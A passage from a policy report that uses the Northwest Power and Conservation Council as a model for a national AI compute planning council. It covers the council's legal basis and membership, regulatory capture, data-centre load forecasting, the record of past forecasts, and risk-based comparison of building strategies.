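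Legislators should get the allotment of votes right at the start, because it is hard to change later. In November 2023, 65 percent of Houston voters approved a measure telling the city to leave any regional council that did not allot votes by population. Two months later the region's transportation council voted to end talks on the change (Community Impact, *What's next for H-GAC after transportation council votes to drop restructuring talks*, 2024). Replacing the region's metropolitan planning organization (MPO) would require the approval of the governor and of officials representing 75 percent of the region's population (Community Impact, *Election results to bring new dimensions to Houston governance*, 2023). Griffith (*Iowa Law Review*, 2021) argues for proportional representation on every MPO board, but courts have been less willing to require it. In a 1974 case, Hartford, Connecticut,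 had nearly 24 percent of its region's people but only five of the 66 seats on a regional council. The court allowed this because the council did not use general powers of government (Sanchez).

### Who may appoint members with power over federal agencies

A US council whose plan binds federal agencies also has to satisfy the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under the clause, the President appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lower-ranking ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is such an officer. Governors appoint the Northwest Council's members, yet Bonneville, a federal agency, must act consistently with the council's plan.

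Homebuilders challenged this arrangement after the Council's 1983 plan set model energy-saving standards for new houses. In *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Northwest Power Planning Council* (1986), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Council by two votes to one.

The court first decided that the Council was an interstate compact, an agreement between states that needs Congress's consent if it affects federal power. All four states had passed laws to join, and Congress could consent in advance and attach conditions. The judges then concluded that the members served under the compact rather than under federal law, because the Council would not exist without the state laws, and state law governed the members' appointment and pay. The Appointments Clause therefore did not apply, whether or not the members' authority was significant. The judges added that the clause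 protects the balance between Congress and the President, which the Council did not disturb because Congress neither appointed nor removed its members.

The dissenting judge, Beezer, thought the Council was in substance a federal agency. Any of the four states could repeal its law without the others' consent. Three states could have set up the Council and planned for the fourth without its participation, and Bonneville's territory also reaches into Nevada, Utah, Wyoming and California. Above all, the Council's job was to guide a federal agency, which the states had no right to control. Its members could block a major power purchase unless Congress specifically approved the spending. Beezer concluded that Congress could not let governors appoint people with that much authority.

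The federal government defended the Ninth Circuit's result but not all of its reasoning. In their *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in December 1986, Justice Department lawyers argued that the building standards were only recommendations, so state appointees could issue them. They wrote that a veto over a federal agency raised "novel and difficult constitutional questions" that the case did not require the Supreme Court to answer. They also pointed out that Congress, not the states, had written the Council's terms. The Court declined to hear the case in 1987, which left the veto question open. *The Appointments Clause, Innovative Federalism*, a law article from the time, defended the Ninth Circuit's decision.

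A national AI council could not rely on this ruling. The ruling binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states, and it rests on a compact among four neighbouring states that share a river and power system. Fifty states would have to pass matching laws to form a national equivalent, and two members from each would make a council of 100. Only states can join a compact, so AI companies and unions could not. The council would also exist mainly to direct federal purchases, leases and research computers, the feature that troubled both Beezer and the Justice Department. The Supreme Court has since ruled in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that officials whose decisions no superior can review need Senate confirmation.

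Congress therefore has two safer choices. It can create a council that only studies and recommends, with almost any membership, since the *Buckley* judgment allowed people not chosen under the appointment rules to gather and publish information. Or it can create a council whose plan binds federal agencies, which should have federally appointed members. The 1980 Act contains a model for the second choice, because Congress expected a legal challenge. If a court strikes down the Council's structure, the Secretary of Energy must re-create it as a federal agency and choose the members from governors' lists, with at least two names for each seat. But the Secretary may reject any nominee for any reason, and a president with the same power over an AI council could keep rejecting nominees until a friendly one appeared.

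### An AI council, seat by seat

Suppose Congress wanted an eleven-member council to adopt an AI resource plan that binds federal agencies. The groups in the table all have a claim to take part, but not all of them need a vote.

| Group | What it knows | What it may want from the plan | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Future training runs, gains in efficiency | Cheap power, few restrictions | Technical committee |
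| Chip and cloud firms | Orders, deliveries, how busy data centres are | High forecasts that support sales | Technical committee |
| Utilities | Connection requests, building times and costs | Investments that customers will pay for | Technical committee |
| States | Land, water, local opposition | Jobs and tax revenue, with the costs elsewhere | Five votes |
| Labour | Shortages of skilled workers, effects on jobs | Construction work, or protection from automation | Two votes |
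| Household electricity customers | Effects on bills | Low rates | One vote |
| Outside scientists | Independent measurements of AI systems | Research money and computing time | Three votes |
| Security agencies | Theft, misuse, foreign programmes | Secrecy, a lead over rivals | Briefings, no vote |

This division mainly follows the rule that companies selling AI, chips, computing time or power should not vote on how much of them the country will need. Utilities in the Northwest work under the same restriction. However, companies may feel less bound by a plan they had no vote on, which matters because they make most of the investment. Reserving seats for them, as Texas does, would win more of their cooperation, but a developer, a chip firm, a cloud firm and a utility voting together would need only two more votes for a majority on an eleven-member council.

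State seats are the hardest to allocate. Governors could divide into five regional groups, each nominating one member, but the MPO studies suggest that places with votes tend to get more projects. A state holding a seat could therefore get more federal leases and power lines. Rotating each seat among the region's states would spread the benefit, though members would have less time to learn the subject. Congress would also have to decide whether regions with very different populations should have equal votes.

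Labour needs two seats because its interests conflict. Electricians may want more data centres built, while office workers may worry about the software that will run in them. Customers have a seat because no other member would have household bills as a main concern. *A seat at the table?*, a study of public transit's place on MPO boards, found that direct and indirect representation can lead to unequal influence. A governor's appointee also meant to speak for customers would probably put the governor first.

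For the final vote, Congress could adapt the Northwest rule. A plan would pass with six votes if they included at least one from each voting group, or with any eight votes. If all three scientists opposed a plan, it could pass only if all eight other members supported it. The five state members could block any plan by all voting against it.

An AI risk plan needs a different mix of members. Governors have less to add on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so scientists should have more of the votes. Security agencies would also matter more, but they cannot publish much of their evidence. A member with security clearance could review it and tell the others whether it supports the plan, although the public would have to trust that member's judgment.

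### Capture by the companies that know most

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to plan for or oversee. It can happen without bribery or even a vote. A council that just added up AI developers' estimates, as the Northwest's forecasters once did with utilities' estimates, could end up serving the developers even if none of them sat on it. The Texas road study points to the same weakness, since members seem to have influenced the staff's list before the board saw it.

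AI planners would be more exposed to misleading industry information than electricity planners are. The Northwest has many utilities, so the Council's staff can compare one utility's figures with another's. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and outsiders cannot easily check what those companies say they will need next year. A developer, like the utilities of the 1970s, has reason to overstate its needs. It also has reason to understate its models' risks, because a frank account of what they can do may lead to restrictions.

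The Northwest Council has several safeguards that an AI council could copy. Its members must disclose their finances under federal rules, no matter how briefly they serve or how little they are paid, and conflict-of-interest laws apply to them. An AI council's disclosures should cover shares and stock options in developers and chip firms, and Congress could add a waiting period before a departing member may work for such a company. Bonneville's customers can have their comments put on the record, so outsiders can compare what an interested party asked for with what the Council adopted.

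An AI council would need stronger rules on access to data. The Act requires Bonneville and other federal agencies to give the Council the information it asks for, subject to trade-secret law, but this duty does not extend to private companies, and they hold most of the data an AI planner needs. Congress could require developers to report their computing use and expected needs in confidence, and the council could publish only the totals. Staff could then check developers' plans against chip deliveries and signed grid contracts, which are harder to inflate than forecasts.

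The AI council would also need analysts who can question what companies tell them. The 1980 Act caps the pay of the Council's members and officers at a senior federal grade. A similar cap would make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want, and might leave the AI council with junior staff or people on loan from the industry. Companies also have an advantage on advisory committees, even when meetings are open to anyone, because they can pay someone to attend every meeting and a volunteer from a consumer group probably cannot attend them all.

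Court review gives outsiders another way to object. Cavanagh noted in *The Regional Council in Court* that no utility or public interest group challenged the Northwest Council's first plan, and only the homebuilders sued. They lost, but they were partly right about the standards. In October 1986 Bonneville published a study using measurements from houses built to the Council's suggested specifications. It found that builders could meet the energy targets at a reasonable cost, but that the Council's suggested packages of measures were not fully cost-effective. The most expensive measures, which builders also disliked most, could be replaced with cheaper ones. The following month the Council voted to seek public comment on changing its standards.

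## Forecasting demand for electricity and compute

Planners start by forecasting demand. They compare the forecast with what the existing system can supply, and use the gap to decide how much to build, buy or save. The Northwest Council's draft Ninth Plan, published in August 2026, is a useful case because the Council's staff had to forecast demand from data centres, the load that matters most to a national AI planner.

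### How the Northwest Council forecasts load

The Council's staff forecast demand twice. The first, called the "frozen-efficiency" forecast, leaves out any new effort to save electricity. Staff enter it into the computer models used to choose between power plants and savings. If staff had already subtracted the savings, the models would count them twice. After the modeling, staff subtract the recommended savings and publish a second, lower forecast.

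The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's first forecast is deliberately too high and easy to misread. In April 2025, it put demand at 31,000 to 44,000 average megawatts by 2046, compared with about 22,000 in recent years. In *Council releases initial 20-year forecast for Pacific Northwest electricity demand* (2025), officials had to warn the public that actual consumption would be lower.

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Electricity Demand Forecast*, a technical appendix to the draft plan, first divides the region into 13 zones. Each is the territory of a balancing authority, an organisation that keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. Bonneville's zone has 30 percent of the region's load, while the smallest have about 1 percent each. Data centres cluster in a few of these zones, so a single regional total could hide a local shortage.

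Northwest Power and Conservation Council staff fit a statistical model to each zone's monthly demand from 2010 to 2024, splitting it into heating, cooling and everything else. They measure the need for heating in degree days. With a threshold of 55°F, a winter day that averages 20°F counts as 35 heating degree days. They also estimate how many buildings have electric heating or air conditioning, how efficient the equipment is, and how both will change. About 60 percent of the region's homes had some form of cooling in 2020, and the Council's *Ninth Northwest Power Plan* (2026) projects almost 75 percent by 2030. A forecaster who only extended past consumption, as many did in the 1970s, would miss that change.

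Staff then project the inputs to 2046. They buy a commercial forecast of population, jobs and output, and make a second version with slower growth. They forecast data centres, electric vehicles and rooftop solar separately, then add or subtract the results. They convert the monthly totals into hourly demand because the power system has to meet demand in the busiest hour as well as over the whole year.

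Nobody knows which inputs will turn out right, so staff combine them into five growth pathways. The pathways differ in the size and timing of the growth and in how the added demand varies over the day. Data centres add demand early in the period and draw almost the same power all day. Electric vehicles add demand later and mostly charge in the evening, so they raise peak demand more than total demand.

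| Pathway | Economy | Data centres | Electric vehicles | Conversion of buildings to electric heating and cooking | Data centres' share of growth, 2025–2046 | Electric vehicles' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | Higher | High | Higher | Higher | 36.5% | 41.1% |
| Early growth | Higher | High | Lower | Lower | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Late growth | Higher | Medium | Higher | Higher | 17.1% | 46.2% |
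| Mixed bag | Higher | Medium | Higher | Lower | 20.5% | 55.4% |
| Low growth | Lower | Low | Lower | Lower | 15.4% | 69.4% |

The shares in the table come from one of the four weather patterns that staff apply to every pathway. Three patterns come from climate models and vary from year to year, with occasional extreme cold and heat. The fourth repeats a typical year based on 2003 to 2022. Combining the five pathways with the four weather patterns gives 20 futures, or simulated courses of demand. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's public *Load Forecasting* page includes only 15 because it leaves out the typical year, which staff use mainly to separate economic changes from the weather.

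Across the 15 futures with climate-model weather, the region's yearly electricity demand grows by 7,645 to 17,820 average megawatts from 2025 to 2046. Demand would reach about 30,000 average megawatts at the low end, while at the high end it would pass 40,000, roughly double today's demand, in the early 2040s.

Data centres dominate the early growth. In 2030, they add an average of 3,086 megawatts to the regional peak across the futures, against 755 for electric vehicles. In 2046, data centres add 4,009 megawatts and electric vehicles add 10,956.

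The range for electric vehicles is narrow for such a large source of growth. In both vehicle cases, staff assume that Oregon and Washington will meet their target of selling only zero-emission vehicles by 2035. In the lower case, demand is about 15 percent less because people own fewer cars. No pathway covers the states missing the 2035 target, although vehicles account for more than half the growth in two pathways. The hydrogen forecast also depended on government policy. After staff finished it, the federal government cancelled up to $1 billion in funding for the project they had used as the basis for the early years. The Council kept the forecast as a rough stand-in for other industries that may switch to electricity.

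The Council assigns no probabilities to the pathways, but its planners implicitly weight them by drawing two load futures from each when they test strategies. Of the ten futures, four have high data-centre growth, four medium and two low. A reader who thinks the AI boom is as likely to disappoint as to continue would choose different weights.

### Which data centres to count

Staff cannot forecast data centres' electricity demand from population or weather, because a single project can use as much electricity as a city and its arrival depends on permits, construction and whether it can connect to the grid. They instead apply a set of rules to each utility's own figures.

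| Case | Utility expecting large data-centre load for the first time | Utility with past data-centre growth |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The utility's own low forecast or, if it has none, 40% of its projection | The utility's own low forecast or, if it has none, average growth over the past eight years |
| Medium | 80% of its projection | Growth continues at the pace of the past four years |
| High | The utility's medium forecast, all announced projects, or both | The same |

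If a utility that has no data centres yet projects 1,000 megawatts of new load from them and has no low forecast of its own, the low case includes 400 megawatts and the medium case 800. If the 1,000 megawatts is the utility's medium forecast, the high case includes all of it.

Suppose another utility's data-centre load has grown by 50 megawatts a year over the past four years, but by only 30 a year over the past eight. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030, the medium case adds 300 megawatts, and the low case adds 180 unless the utility has published a low forecast.

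Discounting a utility's projection makes sense because developers announce projects that they never build. But a flat discount can only partly correct for double counting. If a developer asks two utilities about the same 500-megawatt data centre and both include it in their projections, staff start from 1,000 megawatts, and the medium case counts 800 megawatts for a project that will use at most 500. Staff also talk to the utilities and may spot the duplicate.

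The Council's appendix gives no evidence for choosing 40 and 80 percent. The best evidence would be a record of how much announced load appeared and how late it arrived. The Council intends to track the growth of high-tech load after it adopts the plan, which could eventually supply that record. Until then the percentages are judgements, but because they are published, utilities and consumer groups can argue for different ones.

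The high case has a different weakness, which is that it goes no higher than what utilities expect or developers have announced, so it leaves no room for unannounced projects. Outside analysts face the same problem. The consultancy E3 estimated that the gap between the region's electricity needs and its supply could reach 18 gigawatts by 2035. According to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026), one of E3's senior partners said the estimate could be much higher with more aggressive data-centre growth.

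The choice of case matters within a few years. In figures that the Washington Department of Revenue (2025) reproduced from the Council, data centres and chip factories add about 2,200 average megawatts by 2030 in the medium case and 4,800 in the high one. The difference is larger than the expected output of the two nuclear plants whose bonds defaulted in 1983. After 2030, the high case grows much more slowly, reaching 6,500 by 2046. Developers rarely announce projects more than a few years ahead, so the slowdown may partly reflect a lack of announced projects for later years. That uncertainty is a reason to widen the forecast range rather than lower the growth rate.

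The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) explains how staff turn the connection requests that utilities report into forecasts of peak demand and yearly consumption. A national planner would need common rules for doing this, because state totals are hard to compare if one state counts every request and another counts only signed contracts.

### Data centres that planners cannot see

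The Council does not know how much electricity the region's existing data centres use. Staff had trouble getting figures, so they estimated the load from the sales that utilities report to the US Energy Information Administration and from utilities' own data where they could get it. The federal records divide sales into residential, commercial and industrial, with no separate category for data centres. If a utility's commercial or industrial sales are growing fast and staff know that data centres have moved in, they attribute the growth to data centres or chip factories.

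This can overstate or understate data-centre load. If a utility's industrial sales rose by 100 megawatts, 70 from a data centre and 30 from a new food factory, staff would count all 100 as data-centre load. If a 100-megawatt data centre opened while a paper mill using 40 megawatts closed, staff would count only the net rise of 60. They may also miss small data centres inside office buildings.

Such errors carry over into the forecast. The medium case extends the estimated growth of the past four years, so if staff overstate that growth by 10 megawatts a year, they overstate the 2030 load by 60. The 2024 load is also an estimate, so if staff can only estimate the load again in 2030, they will not be able to tell whether a mismatch comes from a bad forecast or bad estimates.

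A national AI planner with no power to compel disclosure would have less to work with than an electricity planner. A utility knows how much electricity it sells to each customer, even if it keeps the figure confidential, but no outside organisation has a comparable record of how many chips a company is running, how busy they are or what share of the work is AI. Electricity data would not answer these questions either, because the same building may train a model one month and run ordinary business software the next. The planner could estimate the national stock of chips from sales, but some of the chips sold may be in a warehouse or abroad.

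Confidential reporting by developers would close part of this gap. For forecasting, the planner would mainly need each large site's measured load, contracted maximum, opening date and contract end date, none of which reveals how a company trains its models. Contract end dates would be especially valuable because companies have much less reason to announce leaving a site than opening one. Without compulsory reporting, the planner would depend on what companies chose to share, and those with expansion plans would probably share the most.

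### How past forecasts turned out

The Council's own forecasting record is good but short. Hollen (2001), in *Economic and Electricity Demand Analysis and Comparison of the Council's 1995 Forecast*, compared the forecast with actual electricity sales. The medium case averaged 1.3 percent too high from 1997 to 1999, well within the range the Council considered likely. For commercial customers, it was within 1 percent. For industry, it averaged 3.9 percent too high from 1994 to 1999, or 2.6 percent after correcting a doubtful 1999 figure.

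Some of this accuracy was luck. Employment in electronics grew faster than in the Council's highest case, while employment in paper mills fell below its lowest. Electronics companies used relatively little electricity and the mills used a lot, and Hollen concluded that errors in different industries had largely cancelled out. Hollen worked for Bonneville and had help from the Council's head of economic analysis, so the comparison was not an independent audit. It also covered only the first few years of a twenty-year forecast.

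More importantly, Hollen left out the aluminium smelters and other factories that bought power directly from Bonneville, so the 1.3 percent figure doesn't measure how well the Council forecast their demand. The Council had set the smelters' demand by assumption rather than modelling it from economic trends. The smelters were few, enormous and able to leave, and eventually they all did. Of all the loads in the 1995 forecast, they most resembled today's data centres.

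Utilities did worse over a longer period. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, compared forecasts from plans that 12 utilities in the western United States published between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand through 2014. Eleven of the 12 had overestimated growth in energy use. The total error ranged from 2 percent too low at NorthWestern Energy to 19 percent too high at Portland General Electric. Added together, the 12 utilities' forecasts were about 7.5 percent too high.

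Nine of the utilities also published low and high cases for energy use. The table gives the average yearly growth in each case and the actual growth that followed, with the utilities listed from fastest-growing to slowest.

| Utility | Low | Base | High | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| NorthWestern Energy | −1.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Seattle City Light | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
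| Portland General Electric | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Idaho Power | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% | −0.1% |
| Avista | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.9% | −0.1% |
| Puget Sound Energy | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | −0.2% |
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | −0.4% |
| Sierra Pacific | −0.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | −0.9% |

Actual growth fell within the forecast range only for NorthWestern and PacifiCorp. Carvallo and colleagues name NorthWestern and Sierra Pacific in their text, but their figures put Sierra Pacific's actual growth below its low case. Either way, seven of the nine ranges missed. Sales shrank at Colorado's utility, which had allowed for growth of between 1.6 and 2 percent, a range so narrow that it offered little more protection than a single number.

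The recession that began in 2008 explains much of the error, but not why the utilities kept repeating it. Avista's 2005 plan forecast growth of about 2.4 percent a year through 2014. In 2011, after several years of weak demand, the company still forecast growth of 1.6 percent a year through 2014, while actual sales fell by 1.1 percent a year. Most of the utilities expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions. About three quarters of them relied on outside economic forecasts, mostly proprietary, and none published enough detail for an outsider to reproduce its results.

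Carvallo and colleagues also found that utilities with more industrial customers tended to have larger forecast errors. Some utilities reported that industrial customers often tell them about plans to move in or expand, but rarely about plans to close. Data-centre developers have the same incentives, which is a reason to discount their announcements. The more complex forecasting models did slightly better, but the researchers thought utilities would gain more from preparing for uncertainty than from refining their models. They also found that what the utilities built did not closely follow changes in demand.

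Traffic forecasts show a similar pattern, but not every error in them should be treated as a permanent bias. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts with traffic counts on 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic averaged 6 percent below forecast, and the typical forecast was off by 17 percent in either direction. Yet on roads that opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s, traffic was higher than forecast. After adjusting for unemployment in the years after the recession, the researchers estimated that traffic would have been 1 percent above forecast.

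Railway forecasts were much worse. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005) found in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* that planners had overestimated passenger numbers in nine out of ten rail projects, by an average of 106 percent. Rail projects usually need a large public subsidy, so their promoters have a strong reason to forecast high passenger numbers.

Water forecasts are the closest match for compute because they underestimated gains in efficiency. In *An Assessment of Urban Water Demand Forecasts in California* (2020), the Pacific Institute, a research organisation, found that large suppliers had regularly forecast more demand than there turned out to be. The population grew, but water use per person fell, and the forecasts did not keep up with that decline.

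Most of the errors in these studies were overestimates, but planners should not cut every forecast in response. Demand in the Northwest stayed between about 20,500 and 21,200 average megawatts from 2010 to 2020, then rose to 22,335 by 2025. A planner who distrusted all growth after the flat decade would have lowered the forecast just as demand picked up.

The latest forecasts are too recent to judge. In May 2024, actual loads were still within the range of the Council's previous plan (Northwest Power and Conservation Council, 2024). That month, the Council's staff forecast demand of 25,000 to 26,000 average megawatts by 2029 (Northwest Power and Conservation Council, *Region Continues to Show Progress in Meeting Key Targets*, 2024). To reach even 25,000, the region would have to add about 2,700 average megawatts in the four years after 2025, having added fewer than 1,900 in the previous five.

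### Forecasting compute

The Council's method works because most electrical equipment changes slowly. A house built this year will probably need a similar amount of heating in ten years, and a heat pump lasts for more than a decade. AI's electricity use has no such stable base. It is the product of the number of tasks people give AI, the computation each task takes, and the electricity each computation uses. The computation per task can change more in a year than the efficiency of refrigerators changes in a generation.

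Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents, or 750 times less, under 18 months later. Cost is only a rough guide to computation, since chips also improve and sellers change their profit margins, but much of the fall probably comes from models that need less computation to do the same work.

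Falls on this scale make long forecasts of compute very sensitive to guesses about how much people will use AI. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold in two years. If people then gave AI 100 times as many tasks, total spending would drop by about 40 percent. If they gave it 300 times as many, spending would rise by almost 80 percent. A planner could forecast the efficiency gains correctly and still not know whether to expect a shortage or a surplus.

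When AI tasks become cheaper, people may also ask for longer answers, take on harder problems or run many agents at once, all of which take more computation. Developers behave similarly. A company that learns to train a model with half the chips can use the other half for experiments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, but that compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

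Kaplan's figures also suggest that outsiders are bad at estimating how much compute developers use. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic has an interest in how people measure AI development, but it also has the records of its own training runs. A planner without access to those records would have started its forecast from an inflated figure for training compute.

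Forecasters have overestimated data centres' electricity demand before. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that the country's data centres, which used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, would use more than 100 by 2011 if trends continued. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 in 2014. Operators had moved work from underused office servers to large, efficient facilities, and the recession had slowed purchases of new servers.

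Growth then returned. The same laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, equivalent to about 20 gigawatts running continuously. It projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, or about 37 to 66 gigawatts. The range mainly reflects different assumptions about how many AI chips companies will install and how heavily they will use them. The high end is 78 percent above the low end, only five years after the 2023 estimate. The highest of the Northwest Council's regional forecasts for 2046 is only about a third above the lowest, although those forecasts look 21 years ahead.

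Frozen-efficiency forecasting would therefore not work for compute. If planners held the efficiency of AI models constant for twenty years, their forecast would be far too high, and subtracting the expected gains afterwards would turn it into a guess. Rules for individual sites transfer better. Over the next three to five years, the speed at which companies can build and connect data centres limits load more than demand for AI does. Planners can count sites under construction, transformers on order and signed grid contracts, then discount the rest as the Council does.

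Those limits can also mislead planners about later demand. If developers want 10 gigawatts in a region by 2030 and the grid can connect only 4, recorded growth will be only 4. A planner who extends that growth, as the Council does in its medium case, will carry the grid's bottleneck into the forecast. But developers may no longer want the other 6 gigawatts there, because they may have built elsewhere or found ways to do the same work with fewer chips. A planner would need to ask them again each year and record separately how much they asked for, how much the grid could connect and how much they used.

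## Choosing a strategy that holds up under uncertainty

A range of forecasts shows how wrong a single number could be, but planners still have to decide what to build. The region may run short of power if they prepare for the low end, and customers may pay for unneeded plants if they prepare for the high end. The Northwest Council worked out a way to compare building programmes without first deciding which forecast is right.

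### Options instead of a best guess

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council later recalled that its first plan, finished in April 1983, had no medium or best-guess forecast. Staff published four forecasts and assumed a probability for each, so they could estimate a programme's average cost across all four. The utilities of the 1970s had estimated only the cost if their single forecast came true. In *The Path Along the Ridge*, a discussion paper on the Council's task, Lee argued that the region could manage its risks jointly by choosing a mix of programmes and power plants that could withstand them. Lee credited many of the ideas to an unpublished paper from the Washington State Energy Office.

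The 1983 plan also introduced options, which are projects that a utility sites and designs in advance but builds only if they prove to be needed. A new power plant could take ten years from proposal to first power, and siting and design cost little compared with construction. If siting and design take four of the ten years, a utility that has already done that work has to forecast demand only six years ahead.

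Options would have reduced the overbuilding in the 1970s by shortening lead times, but they would not have prevented it. The utilities' forecasts for 1981–82 were 27 percent too high seven years ahead and still 16 percent too high three years ahead.

### Average cost and the worst tenth

A small example shows what options cost and what they save. Suppose a region will need 400, 800 or 1,000 megawatts of new supply, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Building 1,000 megawatts now would cost 1,000 units. The region could instead build 400 megawatts now for 400 units and pay 30 units for the option to build up to 600 more later, at 1.1 units per megawatt.

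If demand turns out to be 400 megawatts, the second strategy costs 430. If it is 800, the region builds 400 more for 440, for a total of 870. If it is 1,000, the total is 1,090. The average is 0.3 × 430 + 0.5 × 870 + 0.2 × 1,090 = 782, well below the 1,000 it costs to build everything at the start. But in the high case the region pays 90 more.

Planners need a measure of that bad case as well as the average. In 2005 the Council adopted TailVaR90, the average cost of a strategy over the worst tenth of the futures. If staff simulate N equally likely futures and rank the costs from the highest, C<sub>1</sub>, downwards, then

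TailVaR90 = (C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + … + C<sub>k</sub>) / k, where k = N / 10.

With 750 futures, TailVaR90 is the average cost of the 75 most expensive. When futures have unequal probabilities, planners start with the most expensive and work down until the probabilities add up to 0.1, then take the weighted average. In the example, the high case has a probability of 0.2, so it fills the whole worst tenth. TailVaR90 is therefore 1,090 for the options strategy and 1,000 for building everything now.

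The table adds two more strategies. In one, the region builds 800 megawatts now and buys options on the other 200 at the same price per megawatt. In the other, it builds 400 megawatts without options and has to rush any later construction at 1.5 units per megawatt.

| Strategy | Cost if demand is 400 MW | 800 MW | 1,000 MW | Average cost | TailVaR90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1,000 MW now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
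| Build 800 MW now, options on 200 MW | 810 | 810 | 1,030 | 854 | 1,030 |
| Build 400 MW now, options on 600 MW | 430 | 870 | 1,090 | 782 | 1,090 |
| Build 400 MW now, rush the rest | 400 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 880 | 1,300 |

The last strategy is a poor choice because both options strategies have a lower average cost and a lower TailVaR90. The other three form the efficient frontier, the set of strategies with the lowest average cost for their level of risk. Among these, the region can lower one measure only by raising the other, so the choice depends on how much risk it will accept. Moving from 400 to 800 megawatts of early construction adds 72 to the average cost and lowers TailVaR90 by 60. Going on to 1,000 adds another 146 and lowers TailVaR90 by only 30, which is hard to justify unless the region greatly fears a high bill.

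When planners compare average costs, the case for the options strategy is not sensitive to the probabilities. The strategy would still be slightly cheaper than building everything now if the high case had an 86 percent chance and the low case 14 percent. TailVaR90 stays at 1,090 whether the high case has a 20 or a 50 percent chance, but it drops to 1,002 if that chance falls to 6 percent and the middle case takes up the difference. TailVaR90 therefore depends most on the probabilities of rare outcomes, which planners usually know least about.

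### Testing 1,400 plans against 750 futures

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council began using TailVaR90 after the western electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. *Risk Assessment & Management*, a chapter of its 2005 plan, describes how ordinary forecasts undervalued paying customers to use less electricity. Large customers would agree to cut their use for about $100 to $150 per megawatt-hour, but most forecasts rarely showed prices that high, so these agreements looked almost worthless. During the crisis, prices stayed above that level for long periods. Most of the conventional plants that utilities started building in response came too late to help, while farmers who irrigated less and smelters that shut down did more to end the shortage.

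Staff modeled each future as a 20-year course of demand, fuel and power prices, river flows and other conditions outside the region's control. They typically ran about 1,400 plans through 750 futures, roughly a million combinations. By one staff estimate, calculating every hour would have taken more than 85 years of computing time, so they calculated by quarter of a year instead. The software looked for a plan that met a given limit on TailVaR90, then for cheaper plans within the same limit. It repeated this search with other limits until it had traced the efficient frontier.

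The model also had to let the simulated utilities make realistic mistakes. Many planning models assume perfect foresight, so they add each plant exactly when it will be most valuable, and a planner with perfect foresight has no use for options. Council staff instead gave the utilities a rule that used only information available at the time. The utilities projected demand from its growth over the past three years. If they expected a shortage sooner than a new plant could be built, they compared the likely value of different plants and started one. They could delay or cancel it until they had paid for the largest equipment. An earlier version of the rule relied on market prices alone, and the simulated plants often opened after the price spike had passed. Adding the balance of supply and demand to the rule reduced risk without raising cost.

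The Council considered standard deviation, which measures how much a plan's cost varies, but this measure can make overbuilding look safe. In the earlier example, building 1,500 megawatts now would cost 1,500 units in every case, so its standard deviation would be zero, the same as for building 1,000. Its TailVaR90 would be 500 units higher.

The Council did not choose one level of risk for the whole region. The 2005 chapter suggested that doing so might be meaningless, since a utility with cautious customers may reasonably pay more for protection than its neighbour. Staff looked for features that all the plans on the frontier shared, and advised decision-makers to put off any commitment that none of those plans required yet. They said they used models to screen plans, "not as a substitute for experience and judgment."

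The assumed probabilities had a mixed record. Staff put the chance that all the region's aluminium smelters would close during the 20 years at 80 percent, and all of them eventually did. They gave a carbon tax a 67 percent chance, but Congress never passed one. A single miss does not prove that 67 percent was wrong, but it shows that planners can spend money on protection against an event that never happens. The model also left out changes in technology, an omission that would matter far more in a plan for AI.

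### What the draft Ninth Plan proposes

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council kept the 750 futures in its Sixth Plan and explained that each one combined possible carbon penalties, demand growth, prices and river conditions. The draft Ninth Plan uses far fewer futures. According to the Council's *Technical Appendix K*, five demand pathways, three gas price forecasts, ten patterns of price spikes and 90 sets of river, wind and sun conditions make 13,500 possible combinations, but staff sampled only ten for each of seven years between 2028 and 2046. They used the model to find the set of resources with the lowest average cost.

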